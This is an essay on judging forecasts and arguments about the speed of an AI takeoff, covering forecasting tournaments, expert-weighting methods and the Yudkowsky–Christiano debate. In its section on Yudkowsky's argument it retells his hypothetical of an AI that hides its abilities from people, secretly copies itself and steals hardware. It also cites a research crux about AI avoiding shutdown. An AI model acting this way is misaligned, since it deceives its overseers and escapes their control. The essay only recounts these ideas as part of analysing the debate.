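The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is chief scientist, has tested the link between short-range accuracy and long-range opinions more directly. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it scored forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025.

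Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to four results that occurred. The first three are scores on standard language model tests.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
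| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' 2.3% in the olympiad row has a squared error of about 0.95, against 0.71 for the 16% Yudkowsky gave in his bet with Christiano and 0.85 for Christiano's 8%. So two theorists with hardly any scored record did better on an AI question than people selected for their accuracy. But this is one event, and the terms of the bet were not identical to those of the superforecasters' question. All four rows also reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are not four independent tests.

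Superforecasters did better than experts on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters on both AI and hydrogen, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. This suggests that some of the difference in scores came from a general expectation of change rather than knowledge of the subject.

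Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change, or one that continued the current trend. Both rules do well on most short-range questions but would miss a takeoff that broke the trend.

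FRI also compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant. This is evidence that the more accurate participants did not favour any particular view of the risks, so an outsider who gave them more weight would end up with much the same estimate as before. It doesn't prove that skill fails to carry over, because scores from 38 questions contain a good deal of luck, which would push a measured correlation towards zero even if a real one existed. The groups could not settle the matter by discussion either, as four months of it barely moved either side (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

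*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that, in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply or transform the economy to a similar degree. They gave a 3.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by then. Christiano's four-year doubling needs average growth of about 19% a year, so it would include at least one such year, and anyone who defers to the superforecasters has to give it less than a 4% chance by 2070. These low figures mostly reflect doubt that a takeoff will happen by 2070 at all, so they are little help in judging whether one would be fast or slow. The summary also warns that nobody has evaluated superforecasters over such a long period.

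A better test will be possible in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions can be scored. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

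### Forecasts about AI a year ahead

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (FRI, 2026) concluded that the median expert was probably underestimating AI progress substantially.

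GPT-5.2 reached the level forecast for 2030 within weeks, but a commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. Before the survey, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. FRI noted that the problems change over time, and later sets might be harder.

The panel's error is a reason to move its dates for AI earlier, but it isn't evidence for a fast takeoff over a slow one, because people can underestimate a steady, rapid trend as easily as they can miss a sudden jump.

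Another group of forecasters predicted AI test results more accurately, and their results show why we can learn so little about takeoff from such scores. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its readers to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the 421 participants' answers. Most participants were fairly new to the field, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

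Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, they predicted a score of 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecast was too high on one programming test (88% predicted, 80.9% actual) and much too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62% predicted, 82% actual). They did worse on questions outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

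Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, made similar errors. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

Epoch AI then compared the people who expected fully capable machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group did very slightly better, even in a year of rapid progress, but the difference was not significant. A person can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think that the tests measure little of what matters. Epoch AI gives the example of two researchers, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose dates for general AI differ by decades largely because they disagree about how to interpret the tests. Christiano and Yudkowsky could likewise give the same forecast for every test next year and still disagree completely about what happens once AI does the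 research.

### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, describes a whole takeoff month by month, and the group has since graded the early part. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding work early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The takeoff lasts about a year, which is on the border between fast and slow.

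AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with what happened by the end of 2025. For each numerical prediction, the graders worked out how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. They averaged the results within categories such as computing power and revenue, and then across categories, to get a combined figure of about 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but the graders trusted these figures less because seven of the 15 concern computing power.

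The graders also had to choose which version of a forecast to score, and that choice can make the same outcome look either slow or on schedule. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a coding task can be before AI becomes unreliable at it. Progress on that measure was 66% of the pace in the graph that accompanied *AI 2027*. But the graph contained an error, and progress was 104% of the pace in a typical curve from the underlying model. The AI Futures Project disclosed this.

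The scenario's takeoff begins about 21 months after April 2025 and ends about 32 months after it. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these periods become 32 and 49 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

In the simple version, the takeoff now lasts about a year and a half instead of a year. The calculation stretches every part of the scenario equally, which assumes that a delay before takeoff implies a slower takeoff. Nobody observed anything that suggests a longer takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't rely on this calculation for their own forecasts. Kokotajlo's median takeoff lasts about a year, and Lifland's about two.

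One graded prediction concerns the shape of takeoff. *AI 2027* imagined rival companies three to nine months behind the leader, and the graders estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. A small gap favours Hanson and Christiano, who doubted that one project would pull far ahead, though a lead could still open up once AI does most of the research. A commenter objected that different companies now lead in different areas, and that the graders had not said which company they thought was ahead.

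### Cooke's classical model

All of these comparisons use scores that people earned elsewhere, so someone has to judge afterward whether the scores are relevant. The risk researcher Roger Cooke developed a procedure, known as the classical model, in which the scored questions are designed to be relevant from the start. Governments and companies have used it to estimate quantities that nobody can measure in time, such as the risk that an invasive fish species will establish itself in a lake.

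The organiser first writes roughly ten seed questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the organiser does or soon will. Each expert answers both the seed questions and the questions that matter with ranges, for example ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

The organiser then calculates two scores for each expert from the seed questions. Statistical accuracy is the probability that an expert would miss as often as this one did if each of their ranges had a 90% chance of containing the true value. The information score is higher when the ranges are narrower. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight, but an expert whose statistical accuracy falls below a threshold gets no weight.

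Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, and statistical accuracy is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would miss at least as many as they did. Ann gives wide ranges and misses one, scoring 0.65. Ben gives narrower ranges and misses two, scoring 0.26. Carl gives very narrow ranges and misses seven, scoring about nine in a million. If their information scores are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, multiplying the two scores gives about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.00003, so Ann gets 45% of the weight, Ben 55% and Carl almost none. Precision can make up for a slightly worse record, but not for missing most of the questions.

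In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. This is a reason to be wary of confident experts, including those who write about AI.

Testing the weights on the same seed questions used to calculate them would make the method look better than it is. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. On the combined score, averages using these weights beat equally weighted averages in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand.

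The improvement came entirely from precision. On the held-out questions, the weighted averages had twice the information of the equally weighted ones but only 75% of their statistical accuracy. Narrower ranges with less reliable coverage are probably a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable range, but they may not be an improvement for someone who mainly worries that takeoff theorists are overconfident.

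Earlier tests were also less favourable. Robert Clemen found that weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Cooke, who has a stake in the method, argues that these tests were biased against it because they left out one question at a time. Even in the favourable tests, the held-out questions came from the same field as the others, and the organisers had written them for the same purpose. The tests show that accuracy carries over between similar questions, but a question about a programming test and one about takeoff are much less alike.

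### What seed questions for takeoff would look like

The answer to a good seed question about takeoff would depend on what Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about. An organiser might ask how many months it will take a second company to match the best current model on a given test, since rapid copying makes it harder for one project to pull ahead. They could also ask how much of next year's improvement on a test will come in its largest single step. The experts might estimate how much AI tools will speed up researchers in the next controlled trial.

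The last of these bears most directly on the dispute, but it is hard to measure. The AI Futures Project cites a METR trial in which programmers with early-2025 AI tools took longer than those without, and a later survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed. The trial and the survey used different tools, people and methods. An organiser would have to specify one method in advance, because an expert's forecast could be right by one method and wrong by the other.

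Seed questions also can't cover the stage when AI does most AI research, which is where the theorists differ most. Yudkowsky and Christiano might both answer questions about earlier stages accurately. Good answers would still identify the people who understand how AI is developing now. But Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano have never answered a common set of seed questions, so nobody can calculate weights for them.

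The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the panel that comes nearest to this arrangement. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 round in which the same people forecast when AGI will arrive and how METR's measure will change in the near term. Once the near-term results are known, FRI can check whether the more accurate panellists expect AGI sooner or later than the rest.

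### Deferring to Metaculus

An outsider who doesn't want to choose among individual forecasters can use a pooled forecast, which is usually more accurate than most of the forecasts that go into it. In the existential-risk tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts.

In May 2022, Kokotajlo wrote in a comment on Jotto999's post about forecasting records that outsiders who don't know the AI literature can reasonably defer to Metaculus instead of to him or Yudkowsky. He still believed his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but he admitted that he had little track record and expected to do worse than Metaculus on most other subjects. He also noted that the AGI questions would not be settled for years.

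These positions are consistent. Kokotajlo knew his reasons for thinking he was right about AGI, but an outsider who can't judge those reasons can only compare their track records. Metaculus has the better record, which is a reason to trust it over him on AGI if its accuracy on other subjects carries over.

The usual objection to the community forecast is that its dates for AI move too much. Its median for general AI, for example, swung by years during 2022. David Johnston, who was forecasting on a related question, wrote that his date was 2034 when the community's was 2042, and that he moved it to 2026 after Google DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could both play games and handle text. Kokotajlo thought the community should have moved earlier, because Gato combined parts that other researchers had already published.

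Johnston's explanation makes the swing look less foolish. He had doubted that anyone would bother to build a single system with that mixture of skills, and Gato showed that somebody would. Whether anyone builds such a system matters a lot for a question with a fixed list of required skills, but much less for AI progress in general.

A median can also move a lot without a large change of opinion. If a crowd puts only two percentage points of probability on each year around its median, news that moves ten points from later years to earlier ones shifts the median by five years. An outsider should look at the whole spread of dates, and at several months of forecasts, before relying on any single year.

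Johnston also says in his comment that he defers somewhat to the community. If many forecasters do this, the median reflects fewer independent opinions than there are participants, and their forecasts can all move together. Someone who defers to both Metaculus and an expert who has already deferred to Metaculus counts the same opinion twice.

Metaculus medians are still a sensible default for the date of AGI if an outsider has no other way to choose. They don't cover how long takeoff will last, so for that question the outsider has to go back to the theorists.

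### A checklist for choosing another domain

Before giving a theorist or a crowd credit for scores on another subject, an outsider can ask the following questions.

- **How long was the range?** A record on one-year questions supports forecasts for next year. Tetlock's specialists kept their advantage over 25 years on nuclear weapons, but had none on borders at any range.
- **Do the scored questions share a cause with takeoff?** The gap between leading AI companies does, because it affects whether one project can pull ahead. The price of hydrogen doesn't.
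- **Would the two camps have answered differently?** If not, even a perfect score can't favour either of them. The AI Digest survey could not separate people who expect fully capable machines soon from people who expect them later.
- **Did the forecaster beat a simple rule?** Someone who does no better than "no change" or "the trend continues" has not shown any ability to foresee a break in the trend.
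- **Would one rare event reverse the ranking?** In Tetlock's imaginary history, a nuclear war before 2007 was enough.
- **How many independent results are there?** Four AI tests that rose together are closer to one result than to four.
- **Do the people with better scores hold a distinct view of takeoff?** An outsider who finds that they disagree among themselves as much as everyone else does can stop there, because weighting by score will hardly change the answer.

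## Judging arguments without being an expert

Forecasting scores give an outsider little reason to prefer one takeoff theorist to another. The outsider can weigh each theorist's arguments without any settled predictions, but needs some way to tell good arguments from bad ones in an unfamiliar field.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other without first becoming an expert. He discussed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, appraisals of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

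A novice can't check most of a technical argument. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can. When Yudkowsky says that AlphaGo contained little new technology, most readers have to take his word, but they can look up how strong earlier Go programs were. A novice can also learn from how experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other leaves points unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because practised debaters give them too.

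Anyone can read hundreds of pages of Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano answering one another, far more than a juror hears from two expert witnesses. But all three answered their opponents' main points, so this evidence doesn't clearly favour either camp.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they get their views from one another. Suppose an expert has a 60% chance of believing in a fast takeoff if one is coming, and a 20% chance if one isn't. Learning that she believes in it gives a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises an even prior to 75%. If a second expert is equally accurate and formed his view separately, his agreement raises the combined ratio to 9 and the probability to 90%. If he only repeats what she says, the probability stays at 75%, because he would agree whether she was right or wrong.

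Goldman shows that the second expert's agreement can be worthless even if he doesn't always follow the first. If he agrees with her 80% of the time whether she is right or wrong, his agreement adds no evidence that she is right. In most cases it adds some evidence, but less than an independent opinion would. For example, if he agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 60% when she is wrong, his agreement raises the probability that she is right from 75% to about 82%.

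The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts had reached their views independently unless there was evidence against it. Goldman answered that people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. His point applies to takeoff, where writers on both sides have read the same few debates and reuse their examples. Ten posts that endorse Yudkowsky's argument may therefore be little better evidence than one.

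There is no formal qualification in AI takeoff. Hanson's training in economics helps him reason about growth, and experience in machine learning helps people understand how AI improves, but neither covers a period when AI does the research. Informal appraisals conflict. Richard Ngo considers Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on his subject, while Ben Garfinkel would give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no special weight. Praise from an opponent is better evidence than praise from an ally, because an opponent is less likely to give undeserved praise. Christiano's remark that Yudkowsky's overall view in 2008 was better than Hanson's is therefore stronger evidence than the same remark from one of Yudkowsky's colleagues.

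An expert's interests are easier for a novice to investigate. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An organisation that raises money to prevent a sudden catastrophe benefits if people expect one, and a company that sells steadily better AI benefits if people expect a manageable transition. This is a reason to discount the claims of both a little. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating its evidence to outsiders to attract funding. Comparing the two takeoff camps can't reveal such a bias, because both gain if people believe an enormous change is coming.

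Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because novices can later check some claims that only experts can assess now. Only people with special knowledge can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone on the street there will know. Novices will be able to check the central claims about takeoff only once it is under way.

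### Fields where it takes an expert to recognise one

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes the fields where novices have the least basis for judging experts, which it calls cognitive islands. In these fields, people need expertise to evaluate other experts. A cognitive island has no test of expertise that a novice can use and no link to another field with such a test. Plumbing is not an island, because the customer can see whether the tap still leaks.

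Takeoff is close to being an island. It meets the first condition for now, but only partly meets the second because it is linked to machine learning and economics, where people can test some forecasts. However, accuracy on those forecasts may not carry over to takeoff.

Nguyen warns that in a field where it takes expertise to recognise an expert, a novice with poor judgement can pick a bad expert, learn from that expert what good reasoning looks like, and then use the lesson to pick more bad experts. A reader who happens to start with Yudkowsky may learn to see every appeal to past growth as naive, and one who starts with Christiano may learn to see every appeal to sudden thresholds as special pleading. Either reader will then find that all the experts they consider sensible agree. Even so, Nguyen doesn't conclude that novices are helpless.

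One defence is to examine an argument in a way that both camps would accept. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a philosophical paper on Goldman's problem, explains the limits of this. A novice can try to settle the disputed issue or judge the people who disagree about it, and the paper calls the first approach "extremely unpromising" because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. A novice who tries to work out how long takeoff will last is therefore likely to fail. It is more realistic to find out what an argument depends on and whether its author has supplied it.

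### A procedure for checking an argument

The following steps need patience more than technical training.

1. Restate the argument as a list of claims, including any that the author left unsaid.
2. Find the claim that carries the conclusion. Vary each claim in turn and see which one changes the answer most.
3. Check a sample of the factual claims, and choose the sample before looking anything up.
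4. Find the best objection from an informed opponent, and see whether the author has answered that objection or only an easier one.
5. See whether opponents accept the restatement as the argument they reject, and whether the author recognises it too.

### Yudkowsky's argument from self-improvement

Yudkowsky's case that self-improvement compounds suddenly can be restated as four claims. An AI will become good enough to do AI research. Its discoveries will make it better at that research. Each improvement will therefore make the next one come sooner. Nothing outside the AI, such as a shortage of chips or the need for slow experiments, will hold the process back for long. If all four are true, the AI's ability will rise slowly at first and then extremely fast.

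Many gradualists would accept the first two claims. The conclusion depends mainly on how much sooner each improvement comes than the last. In the invented figures below, an AI's research ability takes 12 months to double the first time, and the time for each later doubling shrinks or grows by a constant factor.

| Each doubling takes | First ten doublings | Last five of the ten | The tenth alone |
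|---|---|---|---|
| 50% as long as the one before | 2 years | 3 weeks | 17 hours |
| 90% as long | 6.5 years | 2.4 years | under 5 months |
| 110% as long | 16 years | 10 years | 2.4 years |

In the top two rows, each improvement in AI helps produce the next, but only the top row looks like a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky therefore has to show that AI will speed up AI research, and also that the speed-up will be large and stay large despite any outside limits on research.

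Three factual claims from Yudkowsky's 2021 comments on Christiano's essay can serve as a sample. He said that people can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the delay is bureaucratic. The first half is nearly right, since Moderna settled the design of its covid vaccine within about two days of the virus's genome being published. The second half is too strong, because much of the following year went on trials, which had to run until enough volunteers had caught the virus to show whether the vaccine worked. That kind of delay would slow down an AI as well, at least for any project that needs physical experiments. Yudkowsky also said that humans can't read their own source code or run experiments on copies of themselves, which is true. His third claim was that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech", but there is no agreed way to measure that.

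Christiano makes the best objection, which is that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so progress will already have sped up by then. In his published exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky answers with a story. A company uses an AI to help with a dozen experiments. The company then has the next version work on improving itself, gets a much better one, and gives that one ten times the computing power. The resulting AI realises that it should hide its abilities from people, builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, and steals hardware to improve further.

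Yudkowsky stressed that his view doesn't depend on this story. He offered it as a counterexample, to show that a precursor can exist without having nearly the same effect as its successor. It does show that this is possible, but not that sudden takeoffs are likely. For that, he refers readers to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a longer work in which he tries to use history to set limits on the returns to intelligence. So he has partly answered the objection.

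The last check revealed a misunderstanding of the fast view. Christiano's essay described that view as predicting that economic growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that he expected growth of about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, and that annual growth would never reach 3,000%. An outsider who relied on Christiano's essay would have been testing a claim that the fast view's best-known defender rejects.

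### Christiano's argument from slightly worse AI

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. He therefore expects the world to be changing very quickly already when the incredibly intelligent AI arrives. This argument works only if the slightly worse AI comes early enough for people to put it to use.

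Much of the argument depends on this unstated claim. In every row of the table, a system half as capable comes before the final one, so Christiano's starting point is true, but the time people have to use the lesser system ranges from 17 hours in the top row to more than two years in the bottom row. His argument and Yudkowsky's both depend on how quickly improvements follow one another, and neither man has a measurement of that for AI that does its own research. The table also leaves out single discoveries that cause a large jump, which Yudkowsky thinks are likely and Christiano doesn't.

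The other weak point is the claim that a slightly worse AI would have almost the same effect. Christiano argues from the usual pattern in technology, where whatever people deliberately try to improve tends to improve steadily. Yudkowsky replies by asking for the company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. A reader who looks for such a cryptocurrency won't find one. But Amazon and Bitcoin are famous because they did so much better than their predecessors, so a sample of famous successes will contain more jumps than technology as a whole. To test Christiano's claim fairly, someone would have to choose technologies without knowing how they had developed and then count the jumps.

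The best objection to Christiano is the example of chimpanzees and humans. He replied that evolution was not selecting for technology, and added that the plausibility of this explanation limits how much anyone should learn from the example. Suppose that, if intelligence normally improves smoothly, evolution still had a 25% chance of producing a jump like the human one for the reason he gives. The jump can then be at most four times as likely if intelligence improves in leaps, because no probability exceeds 100%. Someone who began by giving the two views equal odds should therefore put at most 80% on leaps after considering the example.

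This explanation does not refute Yudkowsky's reply that some designs gain many abilities at once, and Christiano has no direct answer to how soon AI developers might reach such a design. Yudkowsky then restated Christiano's position as an argument from ignorance, in which circumstances have changed and so progress will be smooth by default. His restatement mentions that people will be investing directly in real-world impact, but only as a reason why progress could be smooth, whereas Christiano had claimed that this investment makes steady progress much more likely. Christiano could fairly object to this restatement, and Yudkowsky had already rejected Christiano's account of the fast view.

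Both examples show that, to estimate how long takeoff will last, it would help to know whether AI that contributes to research makes each improvement come much sooner than the last or only a little sooner. A reader who has followed them still can't make that estimate, but has a reason to distrust anyone, in either camp, who is very confident without discussing this question.

### Whether months of argument changed anyone's mind

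The procedure assumes that careful attention to arguments can improve a person's beliefs. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on short-range questions, also tested whether arguments would bring the two groups closer together. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams with others from their own group and later in mixed teams. They earned rewards for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. Discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the groups. After four months, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

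One possible explanation was that participants had too many questions and too little time for each. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone, described in its 2024 report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, to look for the sources of their disagreement. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

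The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two groups by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause a very large fall in population, widespread misery or extinction. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such outcomes would happen, which makes the experiment more relevant to takeoff than its main question suggests.

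These results suggest that a few evenings of reading is unlikely to settle the matter, since the participants had more time than most outsiders and had opponents to correct them. The experiments don't show that the arguments were bad. Most participants probably knew the main arguments already and had allowed for them, and someone who hears an argument for the first time can reasonably change their estimate more. But an outsider who moves from 1% to 50% after reading one essay has reacted very differently from people who studied both sides for weeks.

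### Luu's review of futurists

Persuasion experiments can't show whether people with better reasons make better predictions. In 2022, the software engineer Dan Luu examined this by scoring predictions, as written, from old books and articles by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and studying the reasoning behind them. Ray Kurzweil, who expects technological progress to keep accelerating, scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Because nobody on the list had done well, Luu added a few people he remembered as accurate. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s had described the rise of the internet surprisingly accurately, though too loosely to score.

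Luu found that the inaccurate writers tended to apply one or two big ideas to subjects they understood superficially, and seldom studied their own mistakes. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and predicted that the annual gain would exceed a year within ten years. The true figures were about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Anyone who had checked that number would have had good reason to doubt the prediction. The accurate people knew their subjects in detail and criticised their own past errors, often more harshly than their readers did.

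Luu also found predictions that came true for the wrong reasons. Dixon expected people to back up their files online because floppy disks were too small, although much larger portable disks were already common. He correctly expected telephone lines to become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them. The second mistake is a warning to gradualists in particular, because a person can extrapolate a trend correctly and still be wrong about its consequences.

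Luu later reviewed a prominent critic of AI in the same way in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. In 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and cited an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users. Meta's revenue grew 22% that year and 22% the next. Luu thinks Zitron's reasoning most closely resembles Kurzweil's, since both use authoritative-sounding figures that don't support the conclusion. Luu judges results and reasoning separately because someone can reason sensibly and be unlucky, or reason badly and be right every time.

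Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both argue that improvement speeds up further improvement. Kurzweil's poor record shows that such arguments can go badly wrong when nobody checks how strong the feedback is. That record doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose argument relies on a mechanism that has not yet operated rather than on extending a curve.

Luu gives a good example of a conclusion that rests on a single claim. He criticises Bio Anchors, an elaborate model of when AI will transform the world. Its probability for transformative AI can range from 34% to 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025. Luu says somebody without deep expertise in chips picked the estimate of future computing prices "out of thin air". If he is right, the hundreds of pages around it don't make the result much more reliable.

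Judges of past futurists also disagree with one another. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, concluded on his blog Cold Takes that the science fiction writers he had looked at "weren't blindly casting about", but admitted there was no clear standard for calling a record fine or bad. Luu argues that Karnofsky was too generous and in one case misread the data. Karnofsky added up all the raters' votes on a set of Kurzweil's predictions and took 12% of the predictions to be true. When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction instead, only 3 of 105 came out as true.

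When Luu reviewed the reasoning behind past predictions, he already knew how they had turned out, and it is easier to call an argument shallow when its prediction has failed. He also chose the accurate forecasters from memory, which he says may have introduced bias. Readers of takeoff arguments have to judge them without knowing the outcome, and nobody has shown that they can do this reliably. Still, some of the faults Luu found, such as Kurzweil's figure for life expectancy, were visible when the predictions were made.

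### Two reasons to distrust a persuasive argument

In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes following an argument in a field he didn't know well. He read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rearranged the chronology of the ancient world, and it seemed obviously correct. So did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. Alexander concluded that in ancient history, his finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was true, and he decided to accept what professional archaeologists believed.

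A convincing argument can be weak evidence for its conclusion. To take invented figures, if a skilled writer can make a convincing case for 90% of true theories and 80% of false ones, being convinced gives a likelihood ratio of 9 to 8. That raises a 50% prior only to 53%.

Alexander's example is difficult to apply to takeoff because the field has no equivalent of the archaeologists. Its specialists disagree, and a reader who ignores all arguments keeps their first view, which may itself have come from an argument. Readers can also do better than ask whether a case is convincing. A true argument is more likely than a false one to survive a check of its figures and a reply from its best opponent, so passing those checks is stronger evidence than 9 to 8. A reader who finds Yudkowsky convincing on Monday and Christiano convincing on Tuesday should take Alexander's warning seriously and stay close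 to the middle.

In an essay about his scepticism towards AI risk, the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out that people who are worried about AI put far more effort into finding and spreading arguments for the danger than anyone puts into finding arguments against it. If there were 20 good arguments on each side, and people had found 15 for the danger and 3 against it, a conscientious reader who studied all 18 would still get a lopsided impression.

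The worry is weaker for the choice between fast and slow takeoff, since both views have had able advocates who publish at length and answer each other. But it applies fully to what those advocates agree on. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano all expect machines to bring an enormous acceleration eventually, and someone who expects AI to level off has less reason to write essays about takeoff. An outsider can compensate by looking for critics outside the usual forums and by giving some probability to outcomes that neither camp discusses much.

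### The dispute over originality

Yudkowsky worked out many of his arguments before almost anyone else was interested. Commenting on Garfinkel's 2022 post about Yudkowsky's failed predictions, Ngo objected that forecasting in a new field is very different from forecasting the weather, and that anyone who attempts it should expect a mixed record. He said most people with cleaner records had never made a large claim that could fail. Hindsight also makes early ideas look obvious, so readers underestimate how badly they would have done in Yudkowsky's place. Ngo gave much more weight to the fact that the effective altruism community, which tries to do good by careful reasoning, had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views over a decade.

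Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but thought that whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserved unusual weight was a separate question. The first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true; Garfinkel's examples were the covid lab-leak theory and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Pioneers may become attached to their theories, and some are early because they became confident before the evidence justified it. Someone who accepts a theory after first dismissing it has at least shown that they are willing to change their mind. Still, Garfinkel said he would defer somewhat more to a pioneer, all else being equal.

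Part of the disagreement was about what people need from an adviser. Ngo thought that the main benefit of deferring is learning which ideas to take seriously, and that it rarely matters much whether someone who says 90% should say 45%. He later proposed deferring on policies rather than probabilities. Garfinkel answered that by 2022 most of their readers already took the danger seriously, and that the important question was whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the example that if AI is 99.99% likely to destroy the world, preventing an engineered pandemic from doing so matters in only one future out of 10,000, but if the figure is below 50%, it matters in more than half.

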